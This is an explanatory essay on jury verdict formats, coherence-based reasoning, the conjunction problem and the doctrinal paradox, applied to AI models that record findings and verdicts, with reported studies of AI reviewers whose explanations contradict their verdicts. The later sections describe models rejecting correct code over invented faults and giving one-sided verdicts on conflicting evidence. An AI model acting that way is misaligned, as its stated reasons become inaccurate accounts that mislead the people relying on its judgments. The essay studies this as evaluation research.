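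According to Nepveu's *Beyond “Guilty” or “Not Guilty”* (2003), Wiggins and Breckler suggested that the questions made no difference to who won because the jurors could easily see what each answer would lead to, so their overall impressions of the two parties could influence the answers. Burd and colleagues give the opposite explanation for their own result, that their jurors probably didn't realise what the answers implied. If both explanations are right, written questions change the outcome mainly when people can't see what their answers will lead to.

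That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The 1990 jurors considered two claims of defamation instead of one, and Wiggins and Breckler thought their materials might have contained two biases that cancelled out. The 2025 researchers didn't ask jurors what they thought their answers meant. Their form told anyone who answered yes, yes, yes and no to go on and award damages, so an attentive juror could have worked out the rule. In a third experiment, by Schmidt and Diamond in 1998, mock jurors in a case about a defective product were nearly twice as likely to favour the plaintiff with a general verdict as with a special one, according to Greene and Bornstein's *Precious Little Guidance* (2000).

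Studies of damages provide better evidence that knowing the consequences can change a finding. In American antitrust cases, the court automatically triples the amount the jury awards. Diamond and Casper (1992) told some mock jurors about this and not others, and those who knew gave lower awards. How much the plaintiff lost is a question of fact, and the answer shouldn't depend on what the court will do with it. The jurors who didn't know might have added something as punishment, which would explain part of the gap. But among those who knew, jurors who also heard the reason for the tripling gave higher awards than jurors who didn't. Greene and Bornstein take this to mean that jurors had been lowering the figure partly to avoid giving the plaintiff a windfall.

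In 1998, Bornstein found that mock jurors were more likely to hold a defendant liable when the plaintiff's injuries were severe, although the severity of an injury is not evidence of who caused it. The effect almost disappeared when the jurors could not award damages. Bornstein concluded that they had found the defendant liable because they wanted to compensate the plaintiff or punish the defendant.

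A model with the shop's refund policy in its prompt is like a juror who knows the consequences of their findings. Before it fills in the receipt line, it has the information to work out that "no" means no refund.

### Findings that follow the verdict

Jurors can fit their findings to their verdict without intending to. The legal scholar Dan Simon calls this process *coherence-based reasoning*. In complex decisions, according to Simon, "premises and facts both determine conclusions and are affected by them in return". Suppose a shop assistant is unsure whether a crumpled slip of paper counts as a receipt. The customer seems honest, so the assistant leans towards a refund, and the slip starts to look more like a receipt. That in turn makes the customer seem more honest. Eventually the case looks easy to the assistant, even though the slip hasn't changed.

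Keith Holyoak and Simon tested this in 1999 by having people rate their agreement with general points, decide a libel case to which those points were relevant, and then rate the points again. Each person's ratings moved towards the side they had chosen. People who had started with mixed views ended up thinking most of the points favoured the same side.

People can start distorting evidence to fit a conclusion well before they announce a verdict. In experiments by Carlson and Russo (2001), which Burd and colleagues describe, mock jurors in both civil and criminal cases distorted new evidence to fit what they already believed, even after being warned not to. The distortion was greater among jurors who felt surer of the side they favoured. Judgments about questions of law can be distorted too. In an older experiment by Sood, people acting as judges were more willing to accept illegally obtained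 evidence when the crime was more serious.

Burd and Hans (2018) point out in *Reasoned Verdicts* that jurors may decide the outcome first and then go back to the questions, whatever order the court intended. Frank had worried that jurors would do this on purpose. Coherence-based reasoning would lead jurors to the same answers, but they would sincerely believe them. In either case, an auditor would find no contradiction between the answers and the verdict. Putting the questions first doesn't prevent this, because jurors usually favour a verdict by the time they see the form.

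Forms may still be useful under this theory, because findings and verdicts can influence each other. A juror who has to consider a missing receipt may change their mind about the refund. The fifteen jurors who sided with the maid on three of the four questions also don't seem to have worked backwards from a verdict, since someone set on either outcome could easily have made all four answers support it.

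The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed the *story model*, in which jurors turn the evidence into a narrative and choose the verdict that fits it best. Mock jurors in their experiments remembered evidence better when it supported the verdict they had chosen, and sometimes remembered facts that fitted the story but that nobody had presented. If a juror wrote down such a fact as a finding, the finding would be false but consistent with the verdict.

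Pennington and Hastie also found that mock jurors reached verdicts closer to the weight of the evidence when they received it as a story rather than issue by issue. Burd and Hans treat this as a reason to doubt lists of questions. The comparison is loose, though, because Pennington and Hastie rearranged the evidence, not the verdict form. Jurors who get a list of questions at the end of a trial have already had the chance to build a story.

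### Reasons before or after the verdict

If jurors tend to adjust their reasons to fit a verdict, making them write the reasons first might help. John Zhuang Liu tested this in 2018 with judges in China, using cases of corruption and theft that could arouse feelings against the defendant. According to Burd and colleagues, writing reasons before the judgment substantially reduced the effect of emotion, while writing them afterwards did not. This is the most direct human evidence for a findings-first format. However, Liu measured bias, and a less emotional judge could still write findings that don't support the judgment.

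The 2025 defamation experiment also varied whether jurors wrote their reasons before or after the verdict, and found no clear effect. After adjustment for jurors' impressions and moods, the odds of finding for the maid were about 13 times as high with a plain general verdict as with a special verdict, 12 times as high with reasons afterwards and 5 times as high with reasons first. Writing reasons first may therefore have moved jurors closer to the special-verdict result, but the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers treat the two reason-writing groups as comparable.

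This doesn't conflict much with Liu's result, because the defamation case gave the jurors little bias to overcome. The researchers varied the maid's name to suggest that she was Black or white, but 44% of participants later misidentified her race, and the name made no difference to the verdicts. Jurors also reported very little emotion. They were lay people deciding one short case, while Liu's participants had professional training and practice in writing judgments.

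The reasons in this experiment would also have been a poor test for contradictions. Jurors had to write reasons for both sides, so even a consistent juror would have written some against the verdict. Like the evidence lists in Xu's experiment, these answers don't show which considerations the writer accepted.

Zickafoose and Bornstein (1999) tested a simpler rule about order. They had mock jurors in a medical malpractice case either set a total award and then divide it into parts, such as medical expenses and lost income, or set the parts first and then the total. According to Greene and Bornstein, the average total was the same either way. This doesn't show whether order affected consistency within each answer, because individual jurors' parts and totals could match more or less closely without changing the average.

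People can also hold a verdict without having reasons for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people about disturbing but harmless acts, such as consensual incest, and then challenged whatever reasons they gave. Many eventually said they couldn't explain their judgment. If a court or a company then insists on reasons, it will probably get some, but they won't be what led to the verdict.

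### Question trails

Criminal courts in several countries give jurors a *question trail*, an ordered series of questions that leads them through the elements of a charge to a verdict. The jury still states the verdict, so a question trail only encourages a findings-first decision.

New Zealand adopted question trails largely because jurors liked them. In the late 1990s, a handful of judges used written trails. Researchers found that jurors responded well to them and so recommended wider use. By 2017, a district court trial without such guidance was rare, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *verdict on jury reforms*.

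Experiments have been less encouraging. McKay, Nolan and Smithson, in *Effectiveness of Question Trails as Jury Decision Aids*, tested question trails on 92 mock jurors working individually and found only limited benefit, though an experiment that small could easily miss a modest improvement. Spivak, Ogloff and Clough (2019) studied a much larger sample, 1,007 people called for jury service in the Australian state of Victoria. Both teams examined how well people understand and apply the law, not whether a juror's verdict matches that juror's own answers.

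In *Question Trails*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Otago, Goldsmith (2023) reported three experiments on sexual assault cases. People in the United States read a short account of an alleged assault and then received either a question trail or the text of the relevant law. Goldsmith had written some accounts to push readers towards conviction and others towards acquittal, using details that shouldn't have mattered. A useful trail would have reduced the influence of those details. In the first experiment, the trail reversed the bias that appeared without it. In the second, the trail created a bias where there had been none. In the third, neither group showed any bias.

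Goldsmith noticed that verdicts usually depended on one finding, whether the accused reasonably believed that the other person was consenting. A follow-up study with 50 participants showed why this finding was hard to make. Participants confused whether the belief was honest with whether it was reasonable. They also had trouble with the idea that someone could be honestly mistaken and still be to blame.

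Two revised trails then aimed at these misunderstandings, and both produced more guilty verdicts. When only the wording changed, the increase came from jurors who found that the accused hadn't believed there was consent. When both the wording and structure changed, it came from jurors who found that he had believed there was consent, but unreasonably. Comparing the verdicts alone would not have revealed this difference in findings.

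Small changes to the wording of a question altered the finding, and the verdict changed with it, so the two did not have to contradict each other. The revised question trails improved decisions if the original wording was misleading, but made them worse if the new wording was. This should worry anyone designing a form for a model, because checking each verdict against its findings would not show which had happened.

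### Sood's criminal cases

When Sood wrote about criminal verdicts in 2021, only two published studies of verdict format had turned up, and neither was an experiment on criminal juries. Wiggins and Breckler's study used a civil case, and the other was a field study that did not assign formats at random.

Sood has since run experiments on mock criminal cases, and Burd and colleagues summarise them. Some participants gave a general verdict, and others answered a sequence of questions before reaching one. Sood calls the second format a special verdict, but it is a general verdict with questions, and the closest human equivalent of a findings-first model. In the first experiment, the questions did not help people understand the law, yet participants who answered them acquitted more often, so better understanding can't easily explain the change.

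The second experiment involved a mercy killing, where jurors might sympathise with the accused. When he was a white or Black Christian, jurors were more likely to convict him of a lesser crime with a general verdict than with the questions. The format made no such difference when he was Muslim. A developer who tested a form on one kind of applicant could therefore misjudge how it affects others.

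In a separate survey, *Reaching a Verdict*, Sood (2023) asked more than 1,600 people, including judges, lawyers and members of the public, for their opinions but did not test their verdicts. Respondents supported general verdicts with and without questions to a similar degree. In criminal trials, prosecutors, rather than the lawyers of the defendants whom courts had meant to protect, opposed questions most strongly. Many supporters thought that questions would help jurors understand and apply the law, but Sood's first experiment did not find this benefit.

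### Understanding a rule and applying it

Wiggins and Breckler's special-verdict jurors understood the burden of proof better than the other jurors but, as Nepveu reports, were no better at applying it to examples. A test of understanding therefore can't replace a count of contradictions, because someone who can state the refund policy correctly but still grants a refund without a receipt would pass it.

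Jurors' comprehension scores also depend heavily on how they are tested. Greene and Bornstein describe one study in which mock jurors, after deliberating, correctly answered about 90% of multiple-choice questions about compensation. In another, jurors had to recall the elements of their punitive damages instructions unaided, and the median score was 5%.

Research on memory gives some support to the courts' preference for findings over verdicts. In the studies that Nepveu reviews, jurors often answered about 75% of questions about the facts of a case correctly, but only about half of those about the judge's instructions. Deliberation tended to correct mistakes about facts and reinforce mistakes about the law. This suggests leaving the facts to jurors and the application of the rule to someone else. But remembering what a witness said is easier than deciding whether the witness was right, so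 the figures may overstate how reliable jurors' findings are.

Juror satisfaction is even weaker evidence of consistency. In a survey of real jurors that Nepveu quotes, those who had used special verdict forms felt better informed and more confident that their verdict was correct. But jurors who chose a verdict first and then made findings to match would presumably feel confident too, since everything on the form would agree.

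Burd and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come much closer to measuring contradictions. Researchers would give jurors a special verdict form, ask them which side they thought had won, and compare each reply with the outcome that the juror's answers produce under the legal rule. This would give a contradiction rate and show, for example, how many of the jurors who sided with the maid on three questions believed that she had won.

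Testing whether the form reduces contradictions would require a comparison group, which is harder to arrange. Jurors who gave a general verdict would have to answer the same questions afterwards, when they already had a verdict to defend. Some would probably adjust their answers to fit it. Their measured contradiction rate would then be too low, and a form that helped could appear to make no difference.

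## Why sound findings can still yield conflicting verdicts

A count of contradictions between findings and verdicts would include some that arise from sound reasoning. A careful juror with uncertain beliefs can reach findings that conflict with the verdict, and a panel that counts votes can do the same even if every member is consistent. Probability theory also gives a reason to doubt that requiring findings first would help at all.

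### Order and probability

The reason is the chain rule of probability. With *x* for a refund request, *f* for the findings and *v* for the verdict, it states that

*p*(*f* | *x*) × *p*(*v* | *f*, *x*) = *p*(*v* | *x*) × *p*(*f* | *v*, *x*)

The findings-first product on the left and the verdict-first product on the right both equal the joint probability of *f* and *v*, which is the chance that the answer contains both.

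Suppose the customer clearly meets the first two conditions, so only the receipt is in doubt, and the model's joint probabilities are as follows. The numbers are exaggerated to make the arithmetic easy to see.

| | "Refund due" | "No refund" |
|---|---|---|
| "Receipt, yes" | 40% | 35% |
| "Receipt, no" | 3% | 22% |

An answer contradicts itself if it finds a receipt but refuses the refund (35% of answers) or finds no receipt but grants the refund (3%). In a findings-first format, the model writes "receipt, yes" 75% of the time and then refuses the refund in 35/75 of those answers. In a verdict-first format, it writes "no refund" 57% of the time and then "receipt, yes" in 35/57 of those, which also comes to 35% of all answers. A model that represented the joint distribution perfectly and sampled from it would contradict itself 38% of the time in both orders. Coherent probabilities guarantee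 that the contradiction rate is the same in both orders, but not that it is low.

The argument assumes that the instruction about order doesn't change the joint distribution. In a real model it may, partly because computation is limited. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers. If it writes the verdict first and has no private reasoning, it must check three conditions and apply the policy before its first word. The verdict may then be a rough guess that the more careful findings contradict. If the model writes the findings first, it can settle one condition at a time and refer to its answers when it writes the verdict. Private reasoning should remove much of this advantage.

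Training can also lead a model to fit its findings to its verdict. Someone who writes "refund due" at the top of a letter has normally checked the receipt already, so a model trained on such letters learns to treat a stated verdict as good evidence about the facts. If the model then opens with a hasty guess, it may report that there is a receipt to match. This would reduce contradictions between verdicts and findings in a verdict-first format, but make the findings less accurate.

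Finally, the software may not sample from the model's probabilities. It may instead use *greedy decoding*, which takes the most likely token at every step, as in Xu's experiment with repeated prompts. With the table above, a findings-first answer would begin with "receipt, yes" (75%) and continue with "refund due" (40 against 35), which is consistent. A verdict-first answer would begin with "no refund" (57%) and then contradict it with "receipt, yes" (35 against 22). The probabilities are the same in both cases, so the order matters only because of the decoding method. Some other probabilities would reverse this result, and only experiments can show which order does better in practice.

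### The conjunction problem

A yes-or-no finding leaves out how sure the decision-maker was. In most American civil cases, the jury should find a fact if it is more likely true than not. Suppose a plaintiff has to prove three independent elements and a juror thinks each is 70% likely. The juror answers yes three times, and the defendant is liable. But the probability that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so a juror asked directly whether the whole claim was more likely true than not should answer no.

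The juror hasn't made a careless mistake. Each finding is probably right, but there is a 65.7% chance that at least one is wrong, and the juror can't tell which.

Legal scholars call this the *conjunction problem*. Schwartz and Sober (2017) explain in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* that it arises if the law holds both that a plaintiff wins by proving each element to the required level and that the whole claim must reach that level. As the number of elements grows, the probability of the whole claim can fall further below that of each element. With fourteen independent conditions, each 95% likely, the chance that all of them hold is under 49%. When any one ground is enough, the conclusion can instead be more likely than each finding. If a housing applicant has two independent possible grounds for refusal, each 40% likely, an official should find neither, although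 there is a 64% chance that at least one applies.

Schwartz and Sober, developing a point that Dale Nance made in 1986, reply that proof of every element should be necessary but not sufficient for a win. The jury would first check that each element meets the threshold, then decide how probable the whole claim is. Schwartz and Sober examined 92 sets of model jury instructions and concluded that only 26 reproduce the problem. Virginia's criminal instructions are among the 26 because they tell jurors that if the prosecution has proved each element, "you shall find the defendant guilty".

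This reply works less well for special verdicts. Schwartz and Sober concede that a juror who answers yes to every question on a typical form has no straightforward way to add that the claim as a whole is improbable. *Death of Paradox*, by the law professor Kevin Clermont, gives the special verdict as the obvious case in which courts enforce proof element by element. The reply has the same weakness when a model fills in one line per condition and leaves the verdict to a program.

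Schwartz and Sober also argue that people exaggerate the gap by treating elements as independent. If they aren't, each probability has to be conditional on the earlier elements being true. A customer who is telling the truth about the date is probably telling the truth about the seal. If the first element is 70% likely, and each of the others is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 56.7%, and the conflict disappears. If we know only that each of three elements is 70% likely, the chance of all three could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

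Other scholars would change the standard or the mathematics. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think jurors should compare the two sides' explanations and choose the more plausible one. Irvine (2024), in *Paradoxes and Probabilities*, illustrates this with a juror who gives the plaintiff's account 35%, the defendant's 25% and some unknown explanation 40%, so the plaintiff would win at 35%. *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) contends that the paradox comes from classical logic and disappears in a logic with degrees of truth. Such logics commonly use a "MIN rule", under which a combined claim is as strong as its weakest element. *Common Sense on Standards of Proof* has an example with elements proved to 0.70 and 0.60, for which multiplication gives 0.42 and the MIN rule would give 0.60. The rule makes findings and verdict agree, but it would score twenty independent elements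 at 0.60 the same as two, which is hard to accept if each can fail separately.

Ordinary people seem to average the elements instead. In four studies by Irvine, most participants did so, and fewer than 10% multiplied them. Participants gave equivalent answers whether a case had two elements or four. When each element passed the test but the product did not, they usually found for the plaintiff.

Someone who averages three elements at 70% gets 70%, so the verdict agrees with the findings. But averaging can produce a different conflict when one element is weak. A juror who thinks three elements are 80% likely and a fourth is 40% likely gets an average of 70%, and would find for the plaintiff in a general verdict but against her on a form that requires all four. This could explain part of the gap in the defamation experiment, where some jurors sided with the maid on all but one question. The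 conjunction problem can't explain why the form was harder for the plaintiff than a general verdict, because it would make the form easier.

Such uncertainty can lead a model to opposite verdicts depending on whether it writes the findings or the verdict first. Suppose a model has coherent probabilities, applies the refund policy without error, and gives each of the three conditions an independent 70% chance of being met. With greedy decoding, it answers "yes, yes, yes, refund due" if the findings come first. If the verdict comes first, it starts with "no refund", which is 65.7% likely. Given that refusal, the first condition still has a 54% chance of being met, so the model writes yes. The second, that the item is unopened, now has only a 41% chance, so it writes no, and it writes yes for the third. The customer therefore reads that they opened the item, although the model initially put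 the chance that they hadn't at 70%.

Neither answer contains a contradiction, so an auditor would pass both. Asking for a probability on each condition would at least show that the case was close. The developer would still have to decide whether the policy means "each condition is probably met" or "all conditions are probably met together", and few written policies specify which.

### The doctrinal paradox

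A group can contradict itself even when no member does. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, gives a sensible reading of Judge C's odd-looking answers, which is that there was no contract, but the defendant would have breached it if there had been one. Each judge applies the law correctly, yet the majority findings imply liability while a majority votes against it. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in 1986, and Kornhauser later named the problem the *doctrinal paradox*.

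The group has two obvious ways to resolve this. In *premise-based voting*, it votes on each finding and derives the verdict from the results, so the defendant is liable. In *conclusion-based voting*, it votes only on the verdict, so the defendant is not liable. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding About Logically Constrained Issues*, point out that when the rule requires every condition, a yes under conclusion-based voting guarantees a yes under premise-based voting, but not the reverse.

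Conclusion-based voting is therefore the stricter method, much as multiplying probabilities is stricter than testing each element separately. *Conjunction and Aggregation* suggests that on panels of judges, voting on outcomes may substitute for multiplication. Ohio's requirement that the same jurors agree on every element of negligence has a similar effect. If the same majority of the three judges had to answer yes to both questions, they couldn't find the defendant liable, because only Judge A did so.

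The same conflict can arise among three independent runs of a model. If each run affirms each of two independent premises with probability 0.6, at least two runs affirm a given premise 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time. Both premises win majorities 0.648² = 42.0% of the time. A single run affirms the conclusion with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the conclusion wins a majority 0.36³ + 3 × 0.36² × 0.64 = 29.5% of the time. Voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion give different results in 12.4% of cases, when the runs split as the three judges did.

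The disagreement can occur even with strong models. If each run affirms each of three conditions 90% of the time, premise-based voting gives a yes in 91.8% of cases and conclusion-based voting in 81.9%.

### Which method is more accurate

The answer depends on the facts. If a run has a 0.6 probability of getting any one premise right, whether that premise is true or false, the chances of a correct verdict are as follows.

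| Truth | One run | Premise-based, three runs | Conclusion-based, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 36.0% | 42.0% | 29.5% |
| One true, one false | 76.0% | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Both false | 84.0% | 87.6% | 93.1% |

When both premises are true, conclusion-based voting is worse than asking the model once. A single run is more likely to wrongly answer no than to answer yes, and a majority vote amplifies whichever answer is more likely. When a premise is false, the same tendency to answer no helps, because no is then correct.

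More voters make the difference extreme. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, showed that if both premises are true, and each voter judges each one correctly with a probability between 0.5 and √0.5 (about 0.71), then as the group grows, conclusion-based voting becomes almost certain to be wrong and premise-based voting almost certain to be right. Above 0.71, both methods become almost certain to be right. The threshold rises with the number of conditions and would be about 0.79 for the shop's three.

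List also describes Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz's distinction between reaching the right verdict and reaching it for the right reasons. If one premise is true and the other false, a panel that gets both wrong still correctly finds "not liable". Premise-based voting is always at least as good as conclusion-based voting at getting both the findings and the verdict right. Conclusion-based voting can be better only if a correct refusal with a false explanation is acceptable.

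A wrongful yes may also be worse than a wrongful no. In *The doctrinal paradox*, Alabert and Farré (2018) compared the methods by their rates of both errors. For a false yes, they used the harder case, in which exactly one premise is true. They proved that premise-based voting is better for any odd-sized group if the errors count equally. With three voters, it stays better until the wrongful yes's share of the total weight on both errors exceeds each voter's accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.6, premise-based voting stops being better when a wrongful refund is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

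With eleven voters at the same accuracy, premise-based voting accepts 56.8% of valid claims and 18.6% of invalid ones, compared with 16.6% and 2.8% for conclusion-based voting. At an accuracy of 0.75, premise-based voting accepts 93.3% of valid claims and 3.3% of invalid ones, compared with 66.5% and 0.8% for conclusion-based voting. Wrongly accepting a claim would then have to be almost eleven times as bad as wrongly rejecting one for conclusion-based voting to be the better choice.

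### How often the paradox arises

List calculates that if all four combinations of answers to two questions are equally likely, three voters produce the paradox 9.4% of the time, and the figure rises towards 25% as the group grows. In a very large group, small changes in the probabilities can make a large difference. If each voter affirms both premises with probability 0.49, only the first with probability 0.2, and only the second with probability 0.2, the paradox is almost certain. If 0.49 becomes 0.51, it almost never occurs. With eleven voters, the same change only lowers the probability of the paradox from 35.7% to 34.3%.

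Liu and Xia (2021) extended this to any number of premises and to voters with different probabilities in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*. As groups grow, the worst-case chance of the paradox is zero, shrinks towards zero or stays substantial, depending on the rule and the range of opinions. These figures describe models of voting, and Liu and Xia note that there is little data on how often the paradox happens in real courts.

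Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proved that majority voting can't produce the paradox if the rule can be broken down into constraints that each link at most two statements. "A refund requires a receipt" is such a constraint, but "A customer who meets all three conditions gets a refund" links four statements. Schwartz and Sober's reply to the conjunction problem, which makes the elements necessary but not sufficient, therefore also removes the voting paradox. In both cases, though, three findings of yes would no longer settle whether the customer gets the money.

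### Majority votes over repeated runs

Developers often run a model several times on the same question and take the most common final answer, which is conclusion-based voting. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this method, among others, on small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. Voting raised average accuracy on four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions from 48.6% to 53.2%. They didn't test voting on separate findings.

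The researchers were mainly concerned that models tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority can agree on a wrong answer while a minority has the right one. They built a system that compares lines of reasoning where they diverge. In groups of interacting models, the system beat majority voting by about 3.2 percentage points on average.

Shared mistakes limit how far the voting results apply to repeated runs. Separately sampled runs on one request are independent only in that the random choices in one don't affect another. But the probability of a correct finding varies from request to request. A model that reads receipts correctly 90% of the time overall might misread a particular faded receipt in nine runs out of ten. Voting on that finding would make the error even more likely, and a verdict derived from the vote would inherit it. The formulas therefore require the model's accuracy on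 each request, which can be 0.5 or lower on many requests even when the average is well above 0.5.

How often the two methods disagree also depends on how closely the findings are linked. List shows that the methods never disagree if a run that gets one premise right always gets the other right too. A run that starts by deciding the customer is honest may well answer all three questions the same way, so real disagreement rates could be far below 12.4%. Low disagreement would then be a sign that the findings aren't separate judgments.

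If a developer reports the majority finding on each condition beside the majority verdict, the findings will sometimes contradict the verdict even if every run was consistent. An auditor who saw only the combined report would blame the model for a conflict that the vote counting created, so contradictions have to be counted within each run, before any voting.

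## How often AI verdicts contradict their own stated findings

When a model fills in one line per condition, a short program can count its contradictions by applying the rule to those lines and comparing the result with the model's verdict. For free-form explanations, the researcher extracts the verdict, an auditor decides which verdict the explanation supports, and the researcher compares the two.

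### Errors in the count

Jin and Chen showed their auditor the verdict and the explanation together. Knowing the verdict may have led the auditor to look for a reading that made the two consistent, as the majority did in *Gallick*. Hiding the verdict is hard because explanations often restate it. For example, one that Jin and Chen reproduce opens with "The code does not meet the requirement".

If contradictions are rare, an auditor's false alarms can outnumber the real contradictions it finds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses contain a contradiction, and an auditor catches 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It will report 67 contradictions, more than three times the true number, and 49 of them will be false alarms.

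Errors of that size are realistic. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, checked whether the reasoning in AI fact-checks was supported by the scientific studies it described. GPT-5 wrote questions about each piece of reasoning and answered them twice, once from the reasoning and once from the study. One of the researchers compared the answers, then rechecked the failures by hand. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the recheck raised the share of lines of reasoning that passed from 50% to 81%. It covered only failures, so any reasoning that had wrongly passed still counted as a pass.

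Human auditors can also disagree badly. Xu had two reviewers read 20 factual claims and decide, among other things, whether the evidence on each was in real conflict. One reviewer picked out three conflicting claims and the other picked out two different ones. They agreed on the remaining 15, but only that there was no real conflict. An auditor's overall agreement with a human check can be misleading in the same way when nearly all the explanations are consistent.

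The auditor needs a third label for explanations that support neither verdict. Findings that conflict with one another also need a label, because no verdict follows from them. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), Lin, Tao and colleagues asked models which of two items came first in time, for every pair in a list of 20. They estimate that on two of the lists, nearly 15% of the answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, would have to be reversed to make all the answers fit a single order. That model is now old, but the test shows that such conflicts can arise on very simple questions.

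A count of contradictions also needs a denominator, preferably a separate one for each verdict, such as the total number of acceptances. A model that rejects nearly everything will have few contradictory acceptances because it accepts so little.

### Code reviews that argue against their own verdicts

Jin and Chen collected more than 700 programming tasks from three public test sets and paired each with a correct program and a buggy one, for a total of more than 1,400 programs. Five models judged, without running the programs, whether each one met its written requirement. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1.

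Each model received three prompts, all of which required a yes or no verdict. The first required nothing else, the second also required a brief explanation after the verdict, and the third required an explanation and corrected code if the verdict was no. Because all three put the verdict first, the study measures contradictions in a verdict-first format, with no findings-first prompt for comparison.

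The auditor found contradictions in every model's reviews, but their direction varied.

| Model | Contradictions | Rejected code that the explanation approved | Accepted code that the explanation faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61 | 93% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 147 | 12% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 27% | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 158 | 28% | 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's contradictions were more evenly split.

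Jin and Chen report only the number of contradictions, so the rates here are estimates. Two prompts asked for explanations, which gives up to roughly 2,900 verdicts with explanations per model. Out of that total, about 2% of GPT-4o's verdicts contradicted their explanations, 3% of Llama's, and 5% of both Gemini's and Mistral's. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because one of the two prompts (the third in the study) didn't ask for an explanation after a yes, so fewer verdicts could be checked.

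The published error rates also allow a rough estimate of the contradiction rate for each verdict. Gemini accepted about 1,070 programs under these two prompts and rejected about 1,800. Around 12% of its acceptances were contradictory, compared with 1% of its rejections, so checking the acceptances first by hand would find contradictions sooner. GPT-4o's 93% mostly reflects how often it rejected programs, which was about 88% of the time. Its contradiction rate was about 2% for rejections and 1% for acceptances, though the acceptance figure rests on only about four cases.

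Some of the acceptances labeled contradictory may be only mildly so. A reviewer can reasonably accept a program and still mention a weakness that the requirement doesn't cover. If the auditor treated any criticism as an argument for rejection, it would have counted such reviews as contradictions. GPT-4o was the auditor for all five models, including itself, and Jin and Chen report no human check of its labels. It has the lowest count in the table, which could mean that it contradicts itself less or that it judges its own explanations more leniently.

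The auditor labelled 313 of Gemini's explanations and 63 of GPT-4o's as either contradictory or unclear. More than half of Gemini's were apparently just unclear, while nearly all of GPT-4o's were contradictions. Merging the two labels would make Gemini look about five times as inconsistent as GPT-4o, although it had about two and a half times as many contradictions.

Asking for corrected code raised GPT-4o's combined count of contradictions from 24 to 39 and lowered Gemini's from 185 to 128. Gemini's drop may not be an improvement, because most of its contradictions involved a "yes" answer, and the prompt that asked for corrected code no longer asked the model to explain a "yes".

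These are old models, and the rates could be quite different now. The later studies below cover some newer models, but not Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

### How the request for an explanation changed the verdicts

The three prompts also produced different verdicts on the same programs. The table gives the results for HumanEval, one of the three test sets. The first figure in each cell is the share of correct programs that the model rejected, and the second is the share of buggy programs that it accepted.

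| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |

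Every model rejected more correct programs and accepted fewer buggy ones with the longest prompt than with the shortest. GPT-4o changed most. On MBPP, the largest test set, it accepted almost no buggy programs, down from 19, but rejected 451 correct ones, up from 184.

The wording of the request must have changed GPT-4o's verdicts, because its explanations can't have. It wrote each verdict before the explanation, and it isn't a reasoning model, so it had no hidden reasoning that could have shaped the verdict. A prompt that also asks what is wrong with the code, and for a corrected version, may imply that something is wrong. An experiment on whether the explanation should come before or after the verdict therefore has to ask for the same findings in both formats. Otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of asking for an explanation for the effect of putting it first.

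Very few of these false rejections would show up in a consistency check. When GPT-4o wrongly rejected 451 correct MBPP programs, the auditor found only 17 contradictory or unclear explanations among all its responses on that test set. Even if all 17 belonged to false rejections, the check would have caught fewer than 4% of them. In the rest, the model invented a fault and then rejected the program for it, quite consistently. (Jin and Chen had more success with a filter that runs the model's proposed fix.)

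### One-sided verdicts on conflicting evidence

Xu studied a different kind of judgment, in which judge models checked factual claims against evidence that human annotators had gathered. The models filled in a form that asks for one to three sentences of reasoning before the verdict. They could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. The dataset labeled 150 of the claims "conflicting".

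One of Xu's examples is the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. Some of the evidence refutes this for healthy people, and some adds a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu calls this a *cherry-pick override*, because the judge has evidence on both sides but its verdict reflects only one.

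Four newer models each judged the 150 claims alone. Mistral Small 4 gave one-sided verdicts on 21% of them, GPT-5.6 Terra on 29%, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30% and gpt-oss-120b on 48%. To prevent such verdicts, the prompt listed four situations that call for "conflicting", included an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refutes", and gave three worked examples. When Xu replaced this guidance with a brief explanation of each label, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

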